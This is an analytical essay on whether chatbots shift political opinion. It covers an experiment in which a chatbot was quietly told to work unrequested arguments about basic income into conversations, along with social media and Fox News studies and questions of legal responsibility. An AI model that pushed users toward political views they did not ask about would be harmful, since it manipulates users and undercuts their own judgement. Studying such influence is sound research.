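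A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. If every conversation had the same half-percent chance of concerning an election, someone who held ten a week for eight weeks would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one election conversation. A few enthusiasts probably account for many of these conversations, which lowers the number of people involved. But Luettgau and colleagues found in a survey that 32 percent of British chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information before the 2024 general election.

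Political use also rises around elections. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics. More than 5 percent were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote.

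These voters complicate the second view. Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and so the hardest to move. That is plausible for a presidential race, but even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates for a local judgeship, and may read little about them apart from the chatbot's answer. An effect that fades within three weeks also lasts long enough to matter if the person votes the same afternoon. The basic income experiment can't measure this kind of influence, because its chatbot slipped an unrequested argument into a conversation about something else.

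### How far the result extends

Velez and colleagues say that some limits of their study make its estimate too high for other cases, while others make it too low. They studied one issue, chosen because opinions on it should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid participants to keep talking and added features that steered them toward economics, and ordinary users get neither the payment nor the features.

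In the other direction, the instruction was deliberately restrained, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive information. The researchers used only a system prompt, without the persuasive post-training that raised models' effects by up to 51 percent in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If that full gain carried over to passing remarks, it would raise the effect from 0.034 SD to only about 0.05. A developer could have more influence by giving its model a general lean to the left or right, which would have a chance to come up in many more conversations. The researchers reply that this would also give outside auditors more chances to detect the lean. Detection would make the influence easier to attribute, but would not reduce it.

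The experiment is much less informative about effects other than opinions on a policy. All three groups used a chatbot for eight weeks, so comparing them isolates the effect of one added instruction. If using the chatbot made everyone write in a more uniform style, or made them less inclined to check a source, the change would be the same in every group and the comparison would miss it. The researchers also asked about trust in the platform and attitudes to AI, and found no clear difference between the groups, but this shows only that the instruction about basic income didn't alter either.

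The chatbot seldom had an opening to mention basic income, whereas a developer's choices about tone, when to agree with the user, and how to lay out reasons can affect nearly every answer. This constant exposure may still have no effect on people, and the basic income result is not evidence either way.

Trust in institutions could change even if chatbots persuade no one. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that chatbots will swing elections but worries about governments, parties and news organisations using AI carelessly. If citizens come to think that AI is making these institutions worse, they may trust them less.

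Advice can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) describes an experiment on inflation with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom were randomly chosen to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most of this group asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The conversation hardly changed their understanding of economic concepts or their explanations for inflation, but it changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. A survey limited to how the economy works would have recorded almost no effect.

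## The view that short experiments miss the effects that matter most

An eight-week experiment compares two groups of people who live in the same country, follow the same news and talk to each other. Supporters of the third view accept that this can show what a chatbot does to individual users in that time, but doubt that it can show what happens to a country where half of adults use the chatbot for ten years. Effects too small to notice in two months could build up. They could also reach the control group through conversation, change what newspapers and schools do, or shape people who have used chatbots since childhood. In each case, an ordinary experiment would understate the total change.

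### Small effects that build up

Suppose, as a toy calculation, that a chatbot shifts its users' opinion of a policy by 0.01 SD every week, and that 95 percent of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. After n weeks, the total shift in SD is

0.01 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / (1 − 0.95).

If people shift by 0.01 SD each week and lose 5 percent of their accumulated shift, the effect reaches 0.067 SD after eight weeks. It keeps rising until the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, at 0.01/0.05, or 0.20 SD. A researcher who stopped after eight weeks would have seen about a third of the long-run effect. Reaching 90 percent of it takes about 45 weeks.

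The long-run figure depends heavily on how much people retain:

| Share retained each week | Shift after eight weeks | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.048 SD | 0.064 SD |
| 95% | 0.067 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 99% | 0.077 SD | 1.00 SD |

The basic income experiment had a margin of error of about 0.035 SD, so a study of that size couldn't reliably tell these three eight-week shifts apart, even though the largest long-run shift is about sixteen times the smallest.

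The 84 percent figure matches the rate of fading that Velez and colleagues measured over three weeks in their side experiment on social media. At that rate, eight weeks would show three quarters of the long-run effect, and their main experiment found no clear growth in the effect over that time.

Supporters of the third view can answer that people may not forget at a constant rate. People might lose most of a new impression within a month and keep a small part of it for good. If a tenth of each weekly nudge never faded, the permanent part would add up to only 0.008 SD after eight weeks but 0.26 SD after five years. No experiment on the scale of those so far could detect the eight-week effect.

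### Effects that reach the control group

Comparing users with non-users normally requires assuming that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which group other people are in. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and spillover violates it.

A second toy calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chatbot's direct long-run effect is 0.20 SD, and people also move half as far as their friends move on average. If everyone uses the chatbot, the direct shift of 0.20 among a person's friends adds 0.10, which adds another 0.05, and so on. With x for the total shift,

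x = 0.20 + 0.5x, so x = 0.40 SD.

The influence of friends doubles the effect. Suppose a researcher gives the chatbot to a random half of the population, so that about half of everyone's friends have it. The average shift across the population is 0.20 SD, and half of that, 0.10, reaches each person through friends. Users move by 0.30 and non-users by 0.10, so the difference between them is 0.20, which leaves out everything that friends added. A larger sample would only make the same wrong estimate more precise, but assigning whole groups of friends together would recover more of the total effect.

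In one very large experiment, messages encouraging people to vote had a larger effect through friends than directly. The messages were randomized among 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that they directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and led another 280,000 to vote through their friends. The researchers could measure the effect through friends because they knew who was friends with whom, and compared the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who didn't.

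The ratio may not apply to chatbots. The influence passed only between close friends, who probably knew each other offline, and voting is easier to copy than an opinion on economic policy. Chatbot conversations are private, so an argument reaches other people only if the user decides to repeat it. After the conspiracy-promoting conversations that Costello and colleagues tested, people mostly kept the changes to themselves, and changes like these have a small multiplier.

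### Newspapers and schools that adapt

The equilibrium effect of a technology is its total effect once people, media and competitors have adjusted to it and to each other. An experiment on scattered individuals leaves out most of that adjustment. For example, a newspaper might change its coverage if half of its readers had a different chatbot, but it won't do so because a few thousand people in a study have one.

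Evidence from cable television suggests that media do adjust. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) studies local newspapers in American counties where more people watched the conservative channel Fox News for reasons unrelated to local politics. The researchers measured slant by comparing the papers' wording with speeches by Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Newspapers in these counties came to use more Republican language, even in reporting on local matters that Fox, a national channel, doesn't cover. The most likely explanation is that the papers followed their readers' new priorities. Someone who never watched Fox could therefore get more conservative news because their neighbours watched it. The study doesn't establish whether the change in the newspapers then affected anyone's vote.

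Schools, courts and employers could adapt to chatbots in similar ways, for instance by accepting a chatbot's summary as the normal starting point for an essay or report. This would affect people who don't use chatbots as well as those who do.

### People who grow up with chatbots

The adults in these experiments formed many of their political views before chatbots existed, but a teenager who asks a chatbot about every news story may form such views with its help.

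Even a large effect on young people would change national opinion slowly. Suppose growing up with the chatbot raises a person's support for a basic income by ten points on average, and people who grew up with it replace 2 percent of the electorate each year. National support then rises by 0.2 points a year, or one point in five years, without any adult changing their mind. An experiment on adults would miss this effect. An experiment on teenagers would have to run for years, and its control group would have classmates, teachers and older siblings who used chatbots.

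Direct evidence for this argument is scarce. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, looked for differences by age and by years since joining Facebook, and found none. But their sample included only adults who already used the platform, so the result doesn't tell us much about children.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

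Researchers have had the same dispute about social media, where they have better data. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics to change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In the Facebook study of like-minded sources, Nyhan and colleagues showed some users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. For three months, such posts made up 36 percent of the feed in the treated group and 54 percent in the control group. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably among the 23,377 participants, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

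Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the platforms' algorithmic feeds with posts in reverse chronological order. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but after three months their polarization and political knowledge had not changed significantly. Showing people fewer reshared posts didn't change their political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

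In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. A control group got $25 to stay away for one week. Deactivation reduced political participation, mostly online, but its effects on polarization, turnout and the perceived legitimacy of the election were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have made people less likely to vote for Donald Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

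Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that such results are weak evidence of what social media has done to society. One problem is that the experiments removed something people had used for years. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would remain about as fluent, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this hysteresis, meaning that removing a cause doesn't undo its effect. Short trials can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear.

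The deactivation experiment compared six weeks off the platform with one, a difference of five weeks. In the toy model of accumulation, someone with a long-run shift of 0.20 SD who stopped for five weeks would still have a shift of 0.20 × 0.95⁵, or 0.155 SD. The experiment would therefore show a difference of 0.045 SD, less than a quarter of the true effect.

The experiments were also subject to spillover, because people with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and shared. In the experiment on like-minded sources, the posts available to participants depended partly on what millions of users with ordinary feeds had shared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such problems usually push estimates toward zero, though they accept that overestimates are possible. They still see a use for individual trials, such as helping one person decide whether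 to take a break from social media.

The researchers who ran the experiments had acknowledged much of this. Nyhan and colleagues wrote that their design could not capture cumulative effects over years. Allcott and colleagues warned that removing Facebook for everyone could change how people get information and what the media cover. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Gentzkow says the team does not rule out that the platforms add to polarization in other ways over time.

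The null results still limit what supporters of the third view can claim. In the toy model, cutting the like-minded share of a feed by a third for three months would undo about 0.03 SD of a long-run effect of 0.20 SD. Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change as small as 0.019 SD in hostility toward the other party in their sample. A slow effect on hostility that reached 0.20 SD would therefore probably have shown up, unless people forget more slowly than the model assumes or most of the effect comes through friends.

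### Switching a feed on and switching it off

If a feed's effects show hysteresis, adding the feed should change people more than removing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both in a single experiment. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and a feed that its algorithm selected. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

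Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). It also made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Among people who had used the algorithm, switching it off changed these opinions by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility toward the other party.

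The researchers also found a likely reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from accounts a user follows. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than they would have otherwise. A user who then switched the algorithm off would have kept seeing those posts.

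Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Only 24 percent of participants had used the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves. They were older and better educated than the rest, and used X more for news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to resemble each other, but people who want more control over their feed might still react differently to losing it.

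The result supports the third view's criticism of the Facebook experiments more than its criticism of chatbot experiments. The researchers could detect the effect in seven weeks when they added the algorithm to people's feeds. Most chatbot experiments also add something, such as an argument or an instruction, so they don't depend on old effects wearing off. But they can't measure the effect of the years in which many participants had already used chatbots, since those years affected the treated and control groups equally.

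In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week. Seeing fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms made people 2.1 degrees warmer toward that party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare these shifts with about three years of the national trend in hostility. But they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the shifts lasted even a month. The same team's guide to the method, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), says the method can't change the feeds of whole groups together, which measuring equilibrium effects would require.

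### Whole towns and campuses

Older media often reached some communities before others, so researchers can compare communities instead of individuals. If a new channel persuades one resident and she persuades her neighbour, both changes count toward the community's result.

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, studied how the spread of Fox News affected voting. The channel joined the cable line-up in 20 percent of American towns between October 1996 and November 2000. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. The researchers estimated that the channel convinced 3 to 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience.

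By 2008 nearly every cable subscriber could watch Fox, so comparing towns with and without it no longer worked. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used its position in the channel list instead. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and the number depended largely on when the local cable company had space to add it. An extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of its position. Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels and how the channels change their politics, and estimated how much lower the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been without Fox:

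| Election | Estimated effect of Fox News on the Republican vote |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points |
| 2004 | 3.59 points |
| 2008 | 6.34 points |

This is a very strong example for supporters of the third view, since a careful study of the 2000 election would have found an effect less than a tenth the size of the one estimated for 2008. But the effect grew because the channel gained viewers and moved further to the right, so the growth doesn't show that the same broadcasts had an increasing effect on the same viewers. The figures for 2004 and 2008 also depend on the model's assumptions about how viewing changes ideology. For chatbots, the example supports the more limited conclusion that an experiment can be right about today's chatbot and its current users but still be a poor guide to a later version with more users.

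Facebook reached American colleges at different times. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered arrival to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health, which they found to be harmful. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) pools several deactivation experiments and similarly estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 SD. The two kinds of study measure different effects, because a person who deactivates alone still lives among people who use Facebook, whereas the campus study compares colleges that had Facebook with colleges that had no users yet.

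Comparing communities means giving up random assignment. If colleges that got Facebook early were already changing in other ways, researchers would attribute those changes to Facebook. Records of who had access can also be wrong. Martin and Yurukoglu found that nearly 40 percent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox actually had it. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller, but here the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points with better data. Even a perfect comparison of towns would miss changes that reached every town, as would happen if Fox changed how national politicians talk.

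### When the long run is smaller

Opponents reply that as people adjust over time, an effect can shrink as easily as grow. People forget, as the side experiment on social media showed, and they may learn to discount a source. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest that the Fox effect could have been temporary, if viewers at first underestimated the channel's slant and later corrected for it. The growing estimates for 2004 and 2008 count against this explanation for Fox, but users might still learn to discount a chatbot they come to see as biased.

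Other people's reactions can also reduce an effect. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews mathematical models of how opinions spread, and in some of them people move away from others' views instead of toward them. If people in the toy calculation responded to their friends' shift by moving half as far in the opposite direction, the equation would become x = 0.20 − 0.5x, and the total effect would fall from 0.20 to 0.13 SD. An experiment that compared neighbours would then overstate the effect of giving everyone the chatbot.

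Competitors may respond as well. MSNBC, another American cable channel, had no obvious slant for its first ten years but moved left from about 2006, while Fox was moving right. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news could explain an increase in polarization about as large as the actual increase in the US population. If rival chatbots moved apart in the same way, their effects on average opinion nationally could cancel out while their users came to disagree more.

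Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a case in which experiments probably overstated how much an intervention would help. Trials of Community Notes, the fact-checks that users attach to posts on X, found large effects on people who saw them. But a model based on data from the 2020 election predicted that the notes would barely reduce overall exposure to false posts, because influential accounts spread them widely before a note appears. Later observational studies confirmed that the notes came too late.

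Opponents also object to how supporters of the third view can use the limits of experiments. If an experiment could have missed an effect, that is a reason to be less sure the effect is zero, but it isn't evidence that the effect is large or runs in the direction people fear. Someone who answers every null result by proposing a longer period or a larger group has made a claim that no result could contradict.

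The more specific versions of this view can be tested, and the results so far are mixed. If years of use had built up large effects, people who had been on Facebook longest might have reacted differently when Nyhan and colleagues changed their feeds, but they didn't. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) cites an early study that followed American adults in 2016 and found no clear link between using Facebook and believing political falsehoods. The X experiment, however, found the asymmetry that hysteresis predicts. Influence through friends was several times larger than the direct effect in the voting experiment, and newspapers did follow Fox. These studies show that slow and shared effects are possible, but none measured a chatbot's effects, so they don't show how large such effects are for any particular model.

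## The view that no single developer or choice can be singled out

Even if researchers proved that chatbots caused the whole three-point rise in support for a basic income, supporters of the fourth view could still deny that anyone can say which developer or rule was responsible. Many people shape a chatbot's answer, most of them without thinking about basic income, and a rival company's chatbot might have given voters much the same answer.

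### Everyone with a part in the answer

In the invented case, at least nine groups contributed to what voters heard:

1. Economists, journalists and forum users wrote about basic income, and their writing became training text.
2. Data curators decided which of that text to keep.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers and marked the one they preferred.
4. Policy staff wrote the behaviour guidelines, including the rule that the chatbot should say which way the evidence leans.
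5. Engineers turned the ratings and guidelines into a reward, the score that post-training teaches a model to maximise.
6. Product teams set the length of answers, the safety filters and the memory of past conversations.
7. Businesses that built services on the model, such as a bank with a budgeting assistant, added system prompts of their own.
8. Users steered the model. Someone who asks why a basic income would work may get a different answer from someone who asks whether it would.
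9. Readers repeated the answer to friends or published it, and some of that text may help to train later models.

Research has found political effects at several of these stages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models start near the political centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. Training on human ratings also shifts their opinions toward those of liberal, higher-income people. Metaxa and Engler cite evidence that training text and system prompts matter too. These findings are compatible because the stages work together. For example, a rule telling a model to say which way the evidence leans produces favourable summaries of basic income only if the model has learned to treat the evidence as favourable. Developers also often change several stages in one update.

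### Unknown shares and blameless shares

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or the institution as a whole. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to judge each official by what that person caused and willed.

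Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument that no single person at a software company makes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate parts, each program depends on others, and the hardware can also fail. Machine learning involves even more people, because developers often start from datasets and trained models that someone else made. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends the problem to chains of companies that build on one another's systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) adds that the companies in such a chain have overlapping duties to assess and reduce risks.

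The phrase "many hands" covers two problems. In one, a person made the decisive choice, but outsiders can't find out who. Metaxa and Engler run a system that puts the same questions to chatbots every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded an apparent rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion, and the rate returned to normal a week later. Someone at OpenAI may have changed a policy or a filter, or the rise may have been chance. Individual users can tell even less. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that someone who gets a balanced answer can't know that another user got a partisan one. Better records would help, and Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms through a model's components "an addressable technical challenge".

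Records don't help assign responsibility when everyone already knows who did what and nobody did anything wrong. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the many-hands problem as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible, but not any individual in it, according to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

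Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call such a case a responsibility void. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they could act autonomously, their conduct helped to cause it, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each goes to one of two equally likely places and they miss each other, though neither could have chosen better. The favourable summaries of basic income could have arisen in a similar way. The raters may have honestly preferred clear answers, the curators may have kept the most cited studies, and the policy staff may have wanted users to hear the evidence.

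Whether this is a void depends on the last of the three conditions. If testing the summaries for slant would have taken little effort, someone at the company had a better alternative. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that people are too quick to conclude that joint action leaves nobody responsible. Braham and van Hees later proved that, when no single person controls the outcome, a decision procedure can rule out voids only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. In the invented case, policy staff might be responsible for the chatbot's tendency to take a side, and the product team for short answers that left out the opposing studies, but nobody would be responsible for the three-point rise as a whole.

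Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, likewise recommends describing outcomes narrowly. It may be impossible to find one person who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but quite possible to find the person who skipped a safety check on the well. But Thompson accepts that even after everyone has received their due share of blame, the damage can far exceed what they could reasonably answer for.

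### Three chatbots with the same slant

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it. Suppose a voter asks three companies' chatbots about basic income before a referendum. All three summaries lean in favour, and any one of them would have persuaded her.

Courts would usually apply the "but for" test here, as in the Lipitor case. If the first company's chatbot had given a balanced summary, the other two would still have persuaded her, so under this test the first company did not cause her change of mind. The same is true of the second and third companies, although she would have kept her old view if all three summaries had been balanced.

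Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test works only when there is no overdetermination. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts how Wright proposed an alternative in 1985, building on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. Under the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. For the first chatbot, that set consists of its summary, the voter's trust in chatbots and her lack of a firm opinion. These conditions were all present and were together enough to persuade her, but the rest would not have been enough without the summary. The first chatbot's summary was therefore a cause, and so were the other two chatbots' summaries.

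The NESS test gives a yes or no but no amount. If the same thing happened across the country, so that any one company's slant would have raised support from 40 to 43 percent, the methods give these results:

| Method | Result for each company | Total for the three |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one company at a time | 0 points | 0 points |
| NESS test | A cause, with no amount | No amount |
| Equal split | 1 point | 3 points |
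| But-for test, all three together | No separate result | 3 points |

The equal split has the right total, but it doesn't predict the effect of any policy. If one company changed its rule, support would stay at 43 percent instead of falling to 42, as the split implies. A regulator would have to change all three rules to see any difference.

Dividing blame equally may also be a mistake. *Who Is Responsible* considers villagers who stone someone to death when half as many stones would have been enough. It argues that each villager is fully responsible for the murder, because otherwise the crime "disappears from accounting". This argument is more convincing for villagers who knowingly act together than for companies that arrived at the same slant separately.

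The NESS test can also count too many things as causes. Suppose the voter changes her mind once she has heard an argument three times, and she hears it from three chatbots, a newspaper and six friends. Any three of these ten sources would have been enough. Each source belongs to a set of three that would not have been enough without it, so the test counts all ten as causes, although none was necessary and none could have persuaded her alone. In *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, Weigand (2019) objects to tests based on causal sets for this reason.

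Overdetermination also requires that the voter would have received the same slant elsewhere. Many people use only one chatbot. If its developer switched to the equal-space rule, they would read a balanced summary and might never ask a rival. In that case, the developer's rule is a but-for cause of what they believe, however many rivals share the slant. The answer changes if we imagine instead that the chatbot never existed, because most of them would have used a rival. So the fourth view is a stronger objection to the claim that a company changed opinion by entering the market than to the claim that one of its rules did.

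The law doesn't always excuse a defendant when the same injury would have happened anyway. Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limit on liability, which applies when a condition for which nobody is legally responsible would almost certainly have caused the same injury. A company could use this defence if voters would have learned the same facts from an honest newspaper, but not by pointing to rivals that had also behaved wrongly.

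### How alike the models are

The three-chatbot example assumes that different companies' models share a slant. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and compared the meaning of the answers. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". The researchers don't know why the models are so alike, but suggest developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote.

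Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that part of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Among pairs of answers that responded to one request with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still had similarity scores above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows whether a group of human writers would have been more varied.

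The evidence on political questions comes closer to supporting the fourth view. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. All of them landed in a narrow region left of the parliament's average, and neither the developer's country nor open or closed licensing predicted where a model landed. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3 percent) than politicians in the same party did (88.6 percent). *PoliticsBench* (2026) similarly found that eight models scored close together on most political traits.

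However, eight leading models differed much more when Barmettler asked them to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 98 percent of the referendums and Grok in 60 percent. Grok voted yes on only three proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at about the same rate. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict the direction of its votes. Support for basic income "in principle" might therefore be overdetermined while support for a particular bill is not. Models also split on some international disputes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), only DeepSeek and Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands.

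Two studies outside politics suggest that switching companies may not bring much variety. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write short reviews, each citing at most ten papers from a random set of 30. The models could read titles and abstracts but had no real information about authors, dates or fame. They favoured the same papers, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company. Even the best mixture of models kept 55 percent of the excess concentration in citations. Eight human experts did not share a preference to a similar degree, though one of them did most of the work.

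Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates how similar the models' judgments are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect.

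Spiro also found that human forecasters' errors from before ChatGPT appeared followed a pattern across topics similar to that of the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models learned the pattern from people, although it rests on only five topics. If a slant on basic income also came from human writing, it would originate with a very large number of people. Each company would still have chosen whether to look for the slant and whether to correct it. Metaxa and Engler insist that chatbots' political behaviour is not accidental and reflects their developers' choices.

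Some slants can easily be traced to one developer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measures whether a company's models respond more favourably to news stories about that company than to stories about others. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15. A rival has no reason to build in a preference for xAI, so if this preference changed what users thought of the company, xAI could hardly argue that users would have picked up the same view elsewhere.

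### Dividing liability by market share

Courts have sometimes made companies pay without proof of which one caused an injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California case from 1980, a woman sued makers of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage. She said her mother's use of it had given her a tumour many years later. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she couldn't identify which one had supplied her mother. The court allowed her to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, unless a company could show that it hadn't made the pills in question. Gifford's *The Death of Causation* (2006) describes the case as bringing compensation without proof of individual causation into the common law.

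Wright and Puppe regard such rules as second-best justice for cases where causation is generally impossible to prove. They note that New York's highest court went further in 1989. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*, it refused to release a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy even if the company could prove it hadn't supplied the plaintiff's mother.

In the invented case, dividing responsibility by market share would assign half of the three-point rise to a company with half the market. The DES plaintiffs, however, had good grounds for blaming the drug but didn't know who had sold it. A chatbot user often knows exactly which company supplied the answer. It is harder to show that the answer changed her mind, and market shares don't help with that.

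Market shares are also a poor measure of influence, because chatbots differ in how much they change users' views. Suppose company A has half of all users and raises their support for a policy by one point on average. Company B has a quarter and raises their support by four points, and company C has the remaining quarter and no effect. The average rise across all users is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4, or 1.5 points. B caused two thirds of that rise and C caused none, but dividing responsibility by market share would assign each of them a quarter.

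### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists often can't say which patients a hazard made ill, but they can estimate how many. They calculate an attributable fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure:

1 − (risk without exposure / risk with exposure).

For the developer's rule, the fraction is about 7 percent, equal to the lower bound on the probability of causation. Climate scientists use the same formula for extreme weather. If greenhouse gases raise the yearly chance of a severe heatwave from 1 to 4 percent, the fraction of the risk attributable to them is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. One can then divide that fraction among countries or companies in proportion to their emissions.

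This method suits questions about a population because nobody has to identify the individuals whose minds changed. But attributable fractions for different causes don't have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose the developer's rule raises support only because the training text favours a basic income. Either the equal-space rule or balanced training text would have prevented the whole three-point rise, so the developer's rule and the training text each account for 100 percent of it, or 200 percent in total. With the three interchangeable chatbots, each chatbot accounts for none of the rise. These figures are correct about what would happen if one thing changed, but a court couldn't use them as shares of responsibility to divide among defendants.

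Dividing responsibility for climate damage according to emissions works fairly well because a tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect whoever emits it. A million chatbot answers can have a large effect or none, depending on what they contain and who reads them. Climate scientists can also simulate the weather without the emissions, using physics-based models checked against long records, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of how a country forms its opinions.

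### The reader's own reasons

These analogies all treat the affected person as passive. A woman exposed to DES before birth had no chance to consider or reject the drug, but a voter who reads a chatbot's summary can check it, argue with it or ignore it. If she agrees with it, her belief depends on her own judgement as well as the company's choices.

In law, such a step doesn't automatically end the company's responsibility. Wright and Puppe describe a "superseding cause" limit, which applies when an injury occurred only because some other, highly unexpected cause intervened. It is not surprising when someone who asks for the evidence on a policy reads a favourable summary and then favours the policy. Her agreement and the summary are both causes of her new opinion. In a randomised experiment, she would count among the people the rule affected, whatever her reasons.

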